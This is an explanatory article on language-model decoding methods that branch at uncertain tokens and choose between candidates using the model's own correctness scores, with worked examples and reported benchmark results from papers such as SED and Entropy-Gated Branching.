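# Steering a language model's decoding by its own estimates of correctness

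## What decoding is and how a model can score its own answers

A language model is a program that takes in a piece of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model works one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer y to a question x is a product of single steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

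Decoding turns these probabilities into text by repeatedly picking a token, appending it and running the model again. The common decoding rules use only the probabilities. A smaller family of methods also prompts the same model to judge whether a full or partial answer is correct, and uses that judgment to choose between texts.

### Four ways to decode one question

Take a question of the kind that Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, use as their opening illustration. I have 3 apples and my dad has 2 more than I have; how many do we have together? The father has 5, so the answer is 8. The tempting mistake is 5. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the first token of its answer (the numbers are invented, and for simplicity each opening has only one continuation):

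| First token | Probability | Full answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 0.40 | 5 | wrong |
| "You" | 0.35 | You have 3 and your dad has 5, so 8 together | right |
| "We" | 0.15 | We have 5 apples | wrong |
| "The" | 0.10 | The answer is 5 | wrong |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Here it writes "5" and stops. Wang and Zhou found real cases of this in PaLM-2 Large, a Google model from 2023, when they asked it questions without telling it to show its working. In one example, they asked for the total price of 16 glasses when each costs $5 but every second glass costs only 60% of that. Greedy decoding gave $60. When they forced the model to start with the tenth-ranked token and then continued greedily, it wrote out the calculation and got the correct answer, $64.

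Beam search keeps several partial answers. At each step it extends every one of them by every possible next token, multiplies the probabilities along each, and keeps the most probable few. This guards against a probable first token that leads only to improbable text, but it doesn't help with the apples problem. If the model stops after "5" with probability 0.9, that complete answer has probability 0.36, while any answer beginning with "You" has probability at most 0.35. *SED* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows the same thing in a real problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Two answers share their opening and split at a single token, where "8" leads to a wrong result and an opening bracket leads to the right one. Beam search would prefer the wrong answer because its text is more probable overall.

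A more thorough search for the most probable output does not solve the problem, because that output can itself be a bad answer. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty string. In its analogy, a coin lands heads 51% of the time, so the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which nobody would expect to see. When Wang and Zhou generated ten paths for each of 100 GSM8K questions and kept the most probable one, accuracy was 37%, compared with 44% for greedy decoding. Correcting for length raised it to 51%.

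Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A temperature T below 1 sharpens the distribution, which is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Top-k sampling then keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. *DoubtLess* (2026) lists the recommended settings for Qwen3, an open-weight reasoning model, as a temperature of 0.6, k of 20 and p of 0.95. On the apples question, this temperature raises the probability of "5" from 0.40 to 0.48, and top-p removes "The". Rescaling then gives 0.50 for "5", 0.40 for "You" and 0.10 for "We", so a single sampled answer is right two times in five.

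A majority vote samples several complete answers and keeps the most common final answer, the a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a). Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoning that different correct solutions reach the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. With 40 samples per question and worked examples in the prompt, the vote raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The procedure needs no scorer, but it does need answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or options. It also fails when the most common answer is wrong. In the apples example, the wrong answer, 5, wins with about 60% of the samples. In the glasses question, the most common answer among the ten paths was $60, which is also wrong. A prompt that gets the model to show its working can change this, because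 it makes openings like "You" more likely.

### How much can hang on one token

The apples example was built so that the first token decides the answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched for decisive tokens in the real output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each position in a base answer, they substituted each reasonably probable alternative token, sampled a batch of continuations and recorded how the final answers shifted. Many answers contained abrupt shifts. On one trivia question, the continuations mostly ended in the correct name, Robin Tunney, up to token 34, then switched to a wrong one, Mia Sara. Some of these "forking tokens" have an obvious effect, since a model that writes 2021 instead of 2024 as the current year will name Queen Elizabeth as head of state. Others were punctuation marks or spaces.

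*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a similar case in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. On a GSM8K problem, the model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. Choosing "invited" instead of the comma, a word the model had ranked second or third, led to a solution that included the host. This is one of three hand-picked examples, so it doesn't show how common such tokens are. The beginning of an answer is also not always the best place to intervene. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, branching in the earliest part of an answer often seemed to lower accuracy.

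### Asking the model for a verdict

If the correct continuation is available but isn't the most probable, a decoder needs something other than the continuation's probability to select it. One option is the model's own estimate of whether the continuation is correct. The standard way to obtain this estimate comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic.

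The procedure takes one extra prompt, which repeats the question, adds "Proposed Answer: 5", asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and ends where the letter should come. The self-evaluation score, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), is the probability the model gives to A as the next token, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. Other versions of the prompt use "Yes" or "True" in place of the letter. Other tokens usually get some of the probability, which a user can correct for by dividing A's probability by the total for A and B. With 0.27 on A and 0.63 on B, the score is 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30.

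This score differs from the answer's token probability. The 0.40 is the probability of writing "5" after the question, while the 0.30 is the probability of writing "True" after both the question and the answer "5". If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.85 when the proposed answer is 8, a decoder that picks the highest-scoring answer will pick 8, whereas greedy decoding, beam search and the vote all picked 5.

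These scores can be read as probabilities if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be right. To measure calibration, Kadavath and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bins of equal count and averaged the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers. A well-calibrated scorer isn't necessarily useful for choosing between answers. If 60% of the answers on a test are right, a scorer that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

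The 2022 experiments tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and code. For the largest model, answers with a score above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Without examples in the prompt, however, scores were poorly calibrated and clustered around 0.5. Adding twenty worked examples largely fixed the calibration but did less to improve how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped more on short answers than on long solutions. The researchers also expected a model's own samples to be harder for it to judge than answers from elsewhere, since they may lie close to the boundary between what it considers valid and invalid. They found that samples from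 smaller models were easier to classify.

Those were mostly base models, trained only to predict text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) recounts later findings that the further training that turns a base model into an assistant tends to damage calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested, even small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly but poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. P(True) performed close to chance in some later tests, including one on questions about tables in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026).

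Current reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. If such a model reasons about a proposed answer before giving its verdict, the probability of the verdict token may carry almost no information. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) tested this in classification tasks by replacing the model's reasoning with text that supported the opposite label. The model's decision flipped, and the probability of the new decision was again extremely close to 1, because the final token merely repeated the conclusion of the text before it. *CALIBER* (2026) instead has the model write out its confidence as a number. This approach also suits users of commercial models, whose providers increasingly withhold token probabilities, as Welleck and colleagues observe.

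### What receives the score

The methods differ mainly in how much text the model scores at a time. Luo and colleagues score a token together with its completion. At a branch point, their decoder would try "5" and "You", write each answer to the end, score both answers, and then choose one of the two tokens. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, score a reasoning step, such as "your dad has 5", and use the scores to decide which partial solutions a beam search keeps.

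Re-ranking samples several complete answers, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring, without changing the decoding itself. It is limited by the samples, since no scorer can pick a right answer that is not among them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures how far selection falls short of this limit as the share of questions with at least one right answer among K samples, minus the share on which the selection procedure picks a right one. Scoring tokens or steps can in principle exceed the limit, because it changes which answers are generated. It also makes the final text depend on many scores instead of one.

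### Why judging might be easier than writing

These methods assume that a model that writes a wrong answer can still recognise it as wrong. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes their working premise as the idea that verifying is easier than generating. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three reasonable arguments for this idea. First, a verdict is a choice between two tokens, while an answer is a long sequence in which any step can go wrong. Second, many problems take a lot of work to solve but are quick to check. Third, people can recognise fine prose that they could not have written.

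Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a formal version. To write only valid text, a model must in effect have settled for each candidate whether it is valid. They turn a language model into a classifier by counting a text as valid when its probability exceeds a threshold, and they test this classifier on a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors. The rate of errors in writing then has a lower bound:

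err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_class is the classifier's error rate, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures miscalibration. When the last two terms are small, a model that writes errors 20% of the time misclassifies at most about 10% of the mixture. This gives only limited support for self-evaluation, because the classifier applies a threshold to the model's writing probabilities, without prompting it for a verdict, and the errors it must catch are random. A model evaluating its own answers must catch the particular errors to which it gave high probability.

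Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a model can usefully score its own answers. Davidson and colleagues trained open models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order in tests on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. But when the researchers then trained the open models on a changed fact, the models wrote the new answer while confirming both the new and the old, so their scores could not help choose between the two.

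Arithmetic looks even less favourable, because the obvious way to check that 8 is right is to do the sum again. On MMLU-Pro and MATH, two sets of examination-style questions, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models verified answers only about as accurately as they produced them, and that smaller models were worse at verifying. Picking the right answer from a list was much easier. Luo and colleagues also considered existing models weaker at evaluating than at writing, and trained their models to judge before using them as judges. The premise therefore needs testing for each model and task.

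Anyone steering decoding this way has to make several decisions, roughly in this order. They first decide where to branch, since scoring every alternative at every token would be too slow, and how many candidates to try there. They then decide how to complete each candidate and how much of the result to score. Next they choose the evaluator (the same model, another model or a trained verifier), the wording of its prompt, and the rule for selecting a candidate from the scores, perhaps combined with the token probabilities. Before relying on the scores, they need to test the evaluator on questions with known answers, to see whether it scores right answers above wrong ones to the same question. Finally, they count the tokens used and compare the results with those of a majority vote using the same number.

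## Deciding where to branch

Most tokens in an answer have no plausible alternative. The usual approach is therefore to measure how uncertain the model is about the next token and branch only when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already calculated the probabilities.

### Measuring uncertainty

The most common measure is entropy. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on, it is

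H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The "surprise" of token i is −ln pᵢ, which is large for improbable tokens, and the entropy H is the average surprise. H is 0 when one token has all the probability and ln n when n tokens share it equally. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats exp(H) as the effective number of plausible continuations. Under the entropy rule, decoding branches at each position where H is at or above a chosen threshold.

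The ratio rule uses only the two most probable tokens and branches when p₂/p₁ is high enough. Luo and colleagues, whose decoder can use either rule, also branch when p₁ is at most one minus the ratio threshold, which covers positions where even the most probable token has a low probability.

The candidates for the first token of the apples answer had probabilities 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The entropy is 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.285 + 0.230 = 1.25, equivalent to about 3.5 equally likely tokens, and the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest is 0.35/0.40 = 0.88. With an entropy threshold of 1.0 and a ratio threshold of 0.75, both rules trigger a branch. Suppose the model then reaches "You have 3 and your dad has" and gives "5" a probability of 0.90 and three other tokens 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The entropy is 0.43 and the ratio is 0.06, so neither rule triggers a branch.

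The rules can also disagree, as the last two rows here show:

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Ratio | Varentropy | Entropy rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.23 | branch | branch |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.95 | continue | continue |
| 0.49, 0.48, 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.23 | continue | branch |
| 0.60, and forty tokens at 0.01 each | 2.15 | 0.02 | 4.02 | branch | continue |

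In the third row, the probability is split between two tokens, but the entropy rule misses this at this threshold. In the fourth, one token is clearly the most probable, but a long tail of improbable tokens raises the entropy.

Varentropy, often described as the variance of the entropy, is strictly the variance of the surprise around its mean:

V = Σᵢ pᵢ (−ln pᵢ − H)²

Varentropy distinguishes two kinds of high entropy. When entropy is high, low varentropy means that several tokens have similar probabilities, and high varentropy means that there is one favourite and a long tail. Varentropy can't replace entropy as a test of uncertainty, since the confident distribution in the second row has a higher value than the uncertain one in the first. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) cites Entropix, an open-source project from 2024, as a decoder that uses both quantities,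 for instance to insert a pause token where uncertainty is high.

### What a threshold costs

If the entropy threshold is too high, the decoder misses branch points. At a threshold of 1.5, for example, it would not branch at the first token of the apples answer. It would write "5" and stop, so no later branch could correct the answer. A threshold that is too low makes the decoder generate needless completions that differ only in wording, and each extra comparison adds a chance that the evaluator will mistakenly replace a good token with a bad one.

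Entropy is very unevenly distributed across tokens, so small changes in the threshold can matter a lot. In two large collections of worked mathematics solutions, *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that only the top 0.5% of tokens had an entropy above about 1.55 or 1.60. A threshold at that level selects about 50 tokens in a solution of 10,000. An alternative is to set the threshold at a percentile, such as the 80th, which selects one token in five. A percentile adjusts to a model or temperature that produces higher entropy throughout. But if the decoder computes the percentile separately for each answer, it will select a fifth of the tokens even when nearly all of them have low entropy.

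A long answer can contain far more branch points than a decoder can practically explore. If the decoder tries two tokens at each branch point and keeps every path, 20 successive branch points produce 2²⁰ paths, more than a million. A decoder that settles on one token before moving on avoids this exponential growth, but with three candidates at each point it still writes 60 completions. Designers therefore cap the number of branch points or paths. However, a run of uncertain but unimportant tokens near the beginning can reach the cap and prevent branching later in the answer.

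### Three methods that branch on entropy

*Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) develops a method that the same group first presented as Entropy-Aware Branching. The method is a beam search over reasoning steps that keeps four partial solutions. For each one, the model writes the next step while the decoder monitors the entropy. If the entropy stays below a threshold, the decoder keeps that single continuation. Otherwise it returns to the first token above the threshold and writes four alternatives from there. It then removes duplicates, scores the remaining candidates and keeps the best four. When only one of the four partial solutions branches, this gives 4 + 3 = 7 candidates, compared with 16 in a beam search that always branches.

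A separate model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores the branches. It was trained to grade reasoning steps and is larger than four of the six models it guides. The results are therefore evidence about where to branch, but not about whether a model can rank its own branches. Compared with ordinary beam search on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, selective branching raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 60.2% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it from 45.8% to 44.2% for Llama-3.2-1B. Both searches used the same evaluator, and selective branching was 31% to 75% faster across the benchmarks.

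Li, Callanan and colleagues justify the design by reporting that 39 of 50 entropy spikes (78%) coincided with a flawed step of reasoning, but they give no matching count for text without spikes. A weak model on a hard problem may write flawed steps most of the time, in which case a spike would be little help in identifying them. The count also doesn't show whether another token at the spike would have avoided the mistake.

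Their threshold tests are more informative. A threshold of 0 branches at every step, and an infinite one never branches and reduces the method to a vote among samples. They measured entropy in bits, so their 1.0 equals 0.69 in the units used above. These are the accuracies on MATH-500 validation questions, in per cent:

| Model | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Never branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
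| Qwen3-8B | 82.4 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.8 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 36.5 | 42.8 |

Qwen3-8B did well across a broad range of thresholds, though at 0.5 it did far worse than when branching everywhere. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B did worse at every selective threshold than at either extreme. On questions from a financial analysts' exam, it did best at a threshold of 4.0, which was its worst setting in the results above. The researchers suggest that a good threshold depends mainly on the model family and carries over between tasks, but the Llama-3.2-1B results don't fit this.

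*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps whole paths instead of pruning them at each step. It branches at a position if the entropy there is above the 80th percentile and the most probable token also passes a test of importance. The test uses attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token, and requires the largest weight to exceed its own 80th percentile. This is meant to screen out words like "the" and "it", where the uncertainty is about grammar. At each branch point the decoder follows the most probable tokens, expanding the shallowest paths first, until the tree has 20 leaves. Every path then continues by ordinary sampling. If each path split in two at every branch point, the tree would reach 20 leaves by the fifth level, so most of the branching happens early.

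Wei and colleagues compared these 20 answers with 20 independent samples from Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their measure, pass@20, is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 20. Across 21 combinations of model and test, the tree did better in 15, equally well in four and worse in two. On MATH-500 it raised the 7B model from 80.6% to 83.4% but lowered the 14B model from 88.4% to 85.6%. The largest gain, from 23.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, is four more problems out of 30. Pass@20 measures only exploration, since the right answer doesn't have to be picked out of the 20. Two of the seven columns of results come from four-option tests such as GPQA, where variety alone can raise the score, because 20 random guesses would almost always include the right option.

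The 7B model did much worse on MATH-500 when it branched at random positions with the same frequency. It also did much worse when the threshold was raised to the 90th percentile, which moved the branches later. The authors infer that early branching may be better. The AIME result in *Fork-Think with Confidence* suggested the opposite, so the best position probably depends on the task and on how the decoder uses its branches.

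Evans and colleagues let entropy decide how many tokens to try. Their decoder, EDEN, computes

B = max(1, ⌊B_max · H / ln |V|⌋)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, B_max is the largest number of branches allowed, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The choice of vocabulary matters a great deal here. For the first apples token, with B_max = 5 and 128,000 possible tokens, the fraction is 1.25/11.76 = 0.11 and the decoder tries only one token. If it first restricts itself to the 20 most probable tokens, as the method permits, the fraction is 1.25/3.00 = 0.42 and it tries two. After each step EDEN keeps the most probable partial answers, and at the end it returns the complete answer with the highest probability, adjusted for length. It never prompts the model for a verdict.

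With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a limit of 400 tokens per answer, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Test | Greedy | Vote of 5 | Beam search, width 3 | EDEN | Expansions, EDEN / beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 80.5 | 598 / 1,200 |
| MATH-500 | 27.4 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 32.8 | 840 / 1,200 |
| HumanEval (code) | 27.0 | 19.6 | 28.8 | 31.3 | 965 / 1,200 |
| SciBench (science) | 4.9 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 1,018 / 1,200 |

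The accuracy differences between EDEN and beam search are within the margins of error, which range from about 2 points on GSM8K to 7 on HumanEval. The saving in expansions (branches explored) is clearer, although uneven branching is harder to run in parallel on graphics processors.

Evans and colleagues also argue mathematically that a fixed budget should go mainly to high-entropy steps. They bound the chance of a mistake at a step by A·exp(−κm), where m is the effort spent there, A grows with the number of plausible tokens and κ shrinks as the options become harder to tell apart. Minimising the total gives

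m = (1/κ) · ln(Aκ/λ)

with λ set by the budget. They conclude that m always rises with entropy, but the formula supports this only up to a point. With A/λ fixed at 10, m rises from 2.3 to 3.5 as κ falls from 1 to 0.2, then drops to 1.5 at κ = 0.12 and to zero at 0.1. When the options are nearly impossible to tell apart, the effort is better spent elsewhere. A "mistake" in this argument also means missing the most probable continuation, which, as the glasses question showed, may be the wrong one.

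### Are the uncertain tokens the ones that matter?

All three methods assume that a different choice at an uncertain token is likely to improve the answer. This can fail when the model is split between "so" and "therefore", where the ratio is near 1 but both words lead to the same answer. The model may also give a wrong token a probability of 0.95, in which case neither rule branches. *Think Twice Before You Write* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists such confident errors as a limitation of its entropy-based decoder.

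The first problem seems to be common. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified planning tokens, which set the strategy of a solution, and compared them with the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. Most of the planning tokens fell in the high-entropy group, but they made up less than 10% of it. The rest included many variations in phrasing. Some of those other tokens may still determine whether the answer is correct, since a single wrong digit can make it wrong.

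Lists of the tokens a model is most uncertain about don't establish where to branch. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) interprets the tokens that most often exceeded its adaptive uncertainty threshold, including "the", "so", "but" and "perhaps", as points where the reasoning can turn. But "the" is also one of the words that Wei and colleagues try to screen out. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found no consensus among earlier studies on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks.

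Changing where the decoder branches gives better evidence for the premise. He et al. had Llama-3.1-8B write an answer, then regenerated from its most uncertain tokens. On altered GSM8K questions this reached 99.2%, compared with 85.3% when regeneration began at random tokens under the same limits, and 75.3% for a single attempt. The procedure checks finished answers for correctness and counts the attempts needed before success, so these figures may be closer to the chance of finding a right answer than to the accuracy a user would get without an answer key, though the advantage over random positions is still large.

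### The case for exploring less

Some earlier methods explore more when confidence is low, while others discard answers that contain low-confidence passages. Li, Su and colleagues start from this conflict in *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025; ICLR 2026). They argue that in reasoning tasks, the model usually can't reliably pick a correct continuation at a very uncertain position, and that trying more tokens there mostly adds errors.

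The researchers fed models the correct solutions to a set of problems. At each position they recorded p₁, which they call confidence, and the rank the model gave the actual next token. They then tabulated how often the first-ranked, second-ranked and lower tokens were correct at each level of confidence. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, when p₁ was above 0.8, the first-ranked token was correct 90.7% of the time and the second 3.9%. At low confidence, tokens of every rank were unreliable.

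That last finding is weaker than it looks, because only the exact word in the reference solution counts as correct. If four wordings are equally good, each will be counted as wrong about three-quarters of the time. Answers with more low-confidence positions were also less accurate, but harder questions could cause both the low confidence and the errors.

Another experiment avoids these problems. The model decoded greedily except when p₁ fell within a chosen range, where it sampled freely, and a majority vote over the answers decided the result. Sampling in the lowest range did not improve accuracy and produced little variety. The largest gains came from sampling where p₁ was between 0.3 and 0.6.

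They turned this into a rule, Greedy-Threshold, which takes the most probable token whenever p₁ is below 0.3. Adding it to plain sampling on GSM8K raised the accuracy of a 32-sample vote from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 75.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but made no real difference at 3 billion. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the accuracy of individual AIME 2024 answers rose from 48.7% to 55.2%, while the accuracy of the 32-sample vote stayed at 92.6%. Two related rules use the table of correctness to exclude tokens whose estimated chance of being right is below 5%.

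Greedy-Threshold conflicts with the branching methods over positions with p₁ below 0.3, where it does not explore and an entropy rule generally does. The first apples token is not one of these positions, since its p₁ of 0.40 is inside the range where sampling helped most. When p₁ is below 0.3, a sampler that draws a bad token has to continue from it, while a branching decoder can write several completions and reject the bad ones, if its evaluator recognises them. That only helps if at least one completion is good. On AIME 2025, Greedy-Threshold raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 samples from 92.2% to 94.4%. The difference is small, but there is no sign that exploring less at those positions made the model miss any solutions.

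### Whether models represent the paths they did not take

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for forks in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. They used Bigelow and colleagues' resampling method to estimate, at each token, the probability of each possible final answer. This outcome distribution measures uncertainty about the answer, which can be low even when the next word is uncertain.

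In the researchers' main example, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to work out the profit or loss on a book. The correct answer was a 3% profit, but at token 114 the model wrote "loss", and from then on nearly all continuations ended in a 3% loss. The researchers built a steering vector by taking the average activations of 500 solutions that ended in the desired answer and subtracting the average activations of 500 solutions with other answers. Adding this vector during generation could push the model towards the correct answer before token 114, but hardly ever afterwards. Across token positions, steering success had a correlation of 0.57, on logarithmic scales, with the probability of the correct answer without steering. The steering study covered only four examples, and this correlation comes from one of them.

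They then trained a simple linear predictor, or probe, to estimate the outcome distribution from the activations at a single token. On ten algebra questions its error was 0.11, measured as a divergence for which 0 is perfect. A probe trained on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, reading the same text had an error of 0.19, and always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Most of the information about the likely answer can therefore be recovered from the text so far, and the model's own activations add some more. The researchers tested each probe on token positions it had not seen, but this doesn't establish that a probe would work on a new question. If it did, a decoder could look for changes in the likely answer directly, without relying on uncertainty about the next word.

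### Evidence that would separate the two views

The dispute turns on a quantity that resampling can measure. At a given position, let a(w) be the share of completions that end in the right answer after token w. The value of branching there is

g = max_w a(w) − a(w₁)

where w₁ is the most probable token and the maximum runs over the candidates. Suppose three positions have the same entropy. At one, every candidate leads to the right answer 70% of the time, so the difference is only wording and g is 0. At another, the top token succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%, so g is 0.6. At the third, every candidate succeeds 10% of the time because the model lacks the knowledge, and g is again 0. Entropy can't distinguish these cases. Nor can it reveal a position where the model puts 0.95 on a token that usually fails while an alternative usually succeeds.

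An experiment would estimate g at many positions and sort the positions by p₁ and entropy. It would use one batch of completions to pick the best token and a fresh batch to measure it, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If g is large mainly where p₁ is below 0.3, the entropy rules are right to branch there. If g is near zero below 0.3 and large between 0.3 and 0.6, a decoder should branch at moderately uncertain tokens and not at the most uncertain ones. The experiment would take a lot of compute, since Zur and colleagues put the resampling analysis of a single answer at millions of tokens.

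A test that needs less compute would give two decoders the same evaluator and the same number of branches, but let one branch only at scores below 0.3 and the other only at scores between 0.3 and 0.6. This is a harder comparison than branching at random positions, as tests have done so far, because most of those positions fall on tokens with no plausible alternative.

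## Completing the branches, scoring them and choosing the token

Luo and colleagues' Self-Evaluation Decoding (SED) chooses between the candidate tokens at a branch point based mainly on the model's evaluations of the completed answers.

### One branch point, step by step

SED decodes greedily until its detection rule finds a branch point. It then takes five steps:

1. The decoder takes the k most probable next tokens and appends each to the text so far, which gives k texts that differ only in their last token.
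2. The model completes each text greedily to the end of the answer.
3. The model receives each completed answer in a new prompt, with the instruction to judge whether it is correct. Its training has taught it to open the verdict with the letter Y or N in double square brackets, so the decoder reads the probability of "Y" straight after the opening brackets. This is the self-evaluation score, e.
4. The decoder combines e with the candidate's token probability, p, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

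   s = α · e + (1 − α) · p

5. It keeps the token with the highest s, discards the completions and continues greedily from that token.

Luo and colleagues set k to 5 and allow at most five branch points per answer, so an answer can take 25 completions and 25 verdicts. They branch as early in the answer as possible because they assume that an early token affects more of the text than a late one.

Their own illustration uses three candidates. Tom's ship sails out at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the question is how long the return takes. Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, has just written "So, the distance he travels is". With α at 0.8, the scores are:

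| Next token | Token probability | Final answer of the completion | Self-evaluation score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.324 | 3.5 hours (wrong) | 0.241 | 0.258 |
| "1" | 0.255 | 5 hours (right) | 0.626 | 0.552 |
| "3" | 0.197 | 5 hours (right) | 0.637 | 0.549 |

Greedy decoding would choose "4" and write "4 − 1 = 3 hours", which treats a time as a distance. The self-evaluation scores rule this out. The other two candidates lead to the same answer and have nearly equal self-evaluation scores, so the method chooses "1", which has the higher token probability.

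### How much the token probability counts

The token probability rarely matters more than that. Take the question about the 16 glasses again, and suppose that the model is about to write its first multiplication. It gives "16" a probability of 0.44 and "8" a probability of 0.40 (the numbers are invented). The completion from "16" multiplies all the glasses by $5 and arrives at $80. The completion from "8" prices eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 and arrives at $64, which is right. If the self-evaluation scores are 0.30 and 0.70, then with α at 0.8 the combined scores are:

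"16": 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.328

"8": 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.640

The second token wins when α × (0.70 − 0.30) exceeds (1 − α) × (0.44 − 0.40). This holds for any α above 0.04/0.44, or about 0.09, so almost any reasonable weight selects the second token.

In the experiments, the ratio rule mostly makes the decoder branch when the second token has at least 80% of the probability of the first. Since the two can't add up to more than 1, the first is at most 0.56 and the gap between them at most 0.11. With α at 0.8, the second token therefore outscores the first if its self-evaluation score is higher by 0.03. Even a candidate with almost no probability needs a lead of only 0.14. The choice therefore depends on small differences between self-evaluation scores, and it is only as good as the evaluator's ability to get those differences right.

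Luo and colleagues picked α separately for each test, using 30 questions from each. They also ran SED with α set to 1, which ignores the token probability. This lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 42.1% to 41.6% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 81.6% on HotpotQA, a test of questions about supplied reference passages. Accuracy fell more, from 41.5% to 38.0%, on XieZhi, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Many of XieZhi's branch points fall on the letter of the chosen option, where the token probability directly reflects the model's answer to the question. That may be why including it helps more on this test.

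In long reasoning, token probability seems almost useless for choosing between plausible candidates. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 500 positions from mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all among the 5% with the highest entropy. At each position, they sampled 128 continuations from every token with a probability of at least 1% and counted how many reached the right answer. They tested how well various scores ranked pairs of candidates whose success rates differed by at least 8 percentage points. Token probability scored 50.9% on their ranking measure, where chance is 50%.

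### Training one model to write and to judge

To train SED's evaluator, Luo and colleagues collected step-by-step answers to the training questions from several other open models, including Mistral-7B and early versions of Qwen and Baichuan. A program labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing its final result with the answer key. They put all the labelled answers into a training set for judging answers, and also put the right ones into a training set for writing answers.

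The model then learned both tasks together by minimising the sum of two losses:

L = −Σ log P(verdict | question, answer) − Σ log P(correct answer | question)

The researchers mixed the two kinds of example about equally. They also balanced right and wrong answers in the judging examples. Without that balance, a model could do well in training by always giving the more common verdict.

One weakness of this recipe is that the training answers came from other models, while in SED the model judges its own completions, which Kadavath and colleagues found to be harder for models.

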